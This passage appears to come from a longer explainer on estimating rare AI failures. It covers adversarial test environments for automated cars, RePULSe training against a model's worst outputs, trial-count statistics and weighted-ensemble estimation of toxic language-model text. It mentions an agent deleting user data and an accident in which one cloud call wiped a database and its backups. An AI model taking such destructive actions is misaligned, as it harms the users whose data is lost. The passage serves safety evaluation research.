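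*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a later version of the procedure. The program starts from critical situations, deletes every step with no estimated crash risk, joins the remaining steps, and passes the reward for a crash back along the shortened sequence. If only 5 of the 200 steps before a crash were critical, the program passes the reward back through 5 steps instead of 200.

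Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on highway and city test tracks, using augmented reality to make it react to simulated vehicles around it. The trained simulated vehicles sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

Such a large gain is possible because crashes are so rare in normal traffic, and the gain is smaller when failures are more frequent. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained the environment as an adversary of the agent being tested. In a small grid world with lava, where the agent failed about 4 times in 1,000, their method needed an average of 552 episodes to settle on an estimate, 35 times fewer than the 19,306 needed with plain sampling.

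Deleting uneventful moments also carries a risk. If the program wrongly estimates that the first moments of an unfamiliar kind of crash are safe, it will delete the data that could have corrected the estimate.

### Training against a model's worst outputs

A simulator can add traps to a coding task, but when a language model writes something harmful, the failure comes from the model itself. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to produce such failures. Their method, RePULSe, does three things at each step:

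1. The main model answers prompts and learns from the rewards as usual.
2. The second model learns to write answers that earn low rewards but that the main model might also write.
3. The training program lowers the main model's probability of writing those answers.

The second model aims to produce each answer in proportion to

main model's probability of the answer × e^(−β × reward)

where β sets how strongly to favor bad answers. With β at 1, an answer with a reward of −5 gets about 22,000 times as much emphasis as an equally likely one with a reward of 5.

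Unlike FIRE, RePULSe doesn't correct the training back to the original average. Its third step has the same average effect as replacing the reward with

reward − α × e^(−β × reward) ÷ average of e^(−β × reward)

where α is a weight the designer chooses. This raises the penalty for the worst answers. Because of the division, the total push against low rewards doesn't fade as those answers become rarer.

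The first test was small enough for Zhao and colleagues to calculate the results exactly. An old model, DistilGPT2, completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and they counted as bad any completion containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly made bad completions less likely, but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing their probability to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

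The main tests used a model with 135 million parameters, which wrote answers of up to 20 tokens, and one with 1 billion parameters, which wrote answers of up to 100. Both models trained on 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke bad answers. An answer counted as bad if the reward model scored it below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger one. All methods could generate the same number of answers, but RePULSe needs two sets of answers per step, so it updated the main model half as often.

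Despite this, RePULSe offered a better trade-off between average performance and bad answers, though with the smaller model this was true only at the lower rates of bad answers. Along each method's best settings, fewer bad answers still meant worse average performance. A simpler version that only changed the reward did less well, as did one that looked for bad answers among the main model's own, so the second model does seem to help. RePULSe also appeared to make the models more resistant to an automated attack, but that test used only ten prompts.

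The method has several limitations:

- It works best when the main model has almost finished learning. In settings where longer training still helped a lot, RePULSe was far behind ordinary methods that made twice as many updates.
- A well-trained model may write so few bad answers that the second model has little to learn from. That is also the situation in which a developer would most need the method.
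- The second model is a generator of harmful text, and could do damage if someone stole or leaked it.

### How many trials without a failure?

After training, the owner needs to know how often the agent still fails. If it fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

A tester needs about 30,000 tasks without a deletion to claim with 95% confidence that an agent deletes data less than once in 10,000 tasks.

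An agent only slightly better than the limit will usually fail this test. An agent that deletes data once in 20,000 tasks has a 22% chance of passing, while the careful policy has a 97% chance. If the tester sees one deletion, they need about 47,000 tasks in total to make the same claim. They can't restart the test after each failure, because an unsafe agent would eventually pass.

Estimating the failure rate takes many more trials than showing that it is below some limit. At the fast policy's failure rate, an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes a million tasks, as calculated earlier. For a system that fails once in a billion trials, the same accuracy takes 100 billion trials, according to Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*.

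Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made similar calculations for self-driving cars in 2016. Their benchmark was the death rate on American roads, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table applies the same formulas to the deletion agent.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deletions, at 1 in 10,000 tasks | Road deaths, at 1.09 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
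| The rate is no higher than this (no failures seen) | 30,000 tasks | 275 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 960,000 tasks | 8.8 billion miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years for the first test and 400 years for the second. If the speed-up that Feng and colleagues found applied in full, the first test would take between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But each result applies only to the version tested, so a developer who changes the software has to repeat the test or argue that the change doesn't matter.

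### Estimating rare outputs of language models

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts these methods to language models. The procedure cuts a finished text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors rare texts. It then uses weights to recover the original probabilities. The researchers demonstrated it on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often the model produces text that is very hard to read.

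*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes several other approaches. One changes the model's parameters until the failure becomes common, then corrects for the change. Another looks for prompts likely to produce a particular token. A third measures the risk for many prompts and extrapolates to the more extreme prompts a widely used model will encounter.

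Their own method, published in October 2026, leaves the model unchanged and samples more from drafts that look likely to turn toxic. Suppose the model starts 100 stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and after a few words 98 look harmless and 2 look dark. The program copies the dark drafts and drops some of the harmless ones until it has 50 of each. The harmless group keeps its total weight of 0.98, or 0.0196 per story, and the dark group keeps its 0.02, or 0.0004 per story. The model then continues all 100 stories, and the program regroups them every few words. If five of the dark stories end up toxic and none of the others do, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

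This estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the drafts, but good groups make it less noisy. Liu and colleagues found that grouping by a toxicity score alone worked badly, since a story's first few words rarely show how it will end. Their best versions group drafts by the model's internal activity first and switch to the toxicity score later.

They tested the method on a small story-writing model and compared it with Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk, two methods that learn to steer a model toward rare outputs. The table shows the results for one prompt, with 14,336 stories per run and 40 runs per method. The plain sampling row is calculated from a separate sample of about a million stories.

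| Method | Average estimate, toxic stories per 100,000 | Typical spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 |
| Weighted ensemble, best two versions | 1.25 and 1.29 | 2.1 and 2.0 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.8 |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.3 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.7 |

The method is less accurate than the averages for its best versions suggest, though these differ from the reference figure by only 1% and 4%. The spread between runs is larger than the estimate itself, so a single run can be badly wrong. Even the average of 40 runs has a typical error of about 25%. The reference figure is also uncertain by more than 25%, because only about 13 of the million stories were toxic.

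The best versions need about half as many stories as plain sampling for the same accuracy, but an estimate with a 10% error would still take about 4 million stories. The method is much better at finding examples. Only about 3 to 6% of runs with the best versions found no toxic story, while about 84% of plain sampling runs with the same number of stories would find none.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, gave harmful answers to particular prompts. With 1,024 answers per run, the average estimates were 14 to 26% off in the three categories they highlight. Failures in these categories were fairly common, making up 0.25% to 3.8% of answers. In the two more common categories, the estimates varied between runs about as much as estimates from plain sampling would, or more. In the rarest category, they varied less than half as much.

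### Failures that nobody has defined

With importance sampling, an estimate is correct only if the sampler can produce every failure that could really happen. Suppose the fast policy deletes data once in 10,000 tasks because of a misleading folder, and equally often in some way that the simulator doesn't include. More simulation will give an increasingly precise estimate of one deletion in 10,000 tasks, which is half the true rate. A simulator built around misleading folders would not have included the PocketOS accident, in which one call to a cloud provider deleted both the database and its backups.

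The trained traffic can only cause crashes its simulator can represent. RePULSe and the weighted ensemble both need a program to score the failure, so they miss any harm the program misses. Methods that search for failures can also end up finding only one kind, such as the most likely one. Corso and colleagues reduce this risk by training several samplers at once.

People have to come up with any broader definition of failure themselves, but the weighted ensemble can then reuse its old samples, because they all come from the original model. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the score at which a story counted as toxic. At the lowest threshold, the grouping methods that use the model's internal activity were off by 1 to 2%. Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk were off by about 60%, because they had concentrated on stories that fit the old definition.

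Testing on ordinary tasks can reveal failures that nobody foresaw, provided someone recognizes them afterwards. A designer can therefore mix ordinary tasks into the sample, which Corso and colleagues call defensive importance sampling. If half of the tasks are ordinary, no outcome gets a weight above 2, so a single unexpected outcome can't dominate the estimate. But the ordinary tasks reveal unforeseen failures no faster than before. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, the designer would need about 60,000 tasks from this mixture to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
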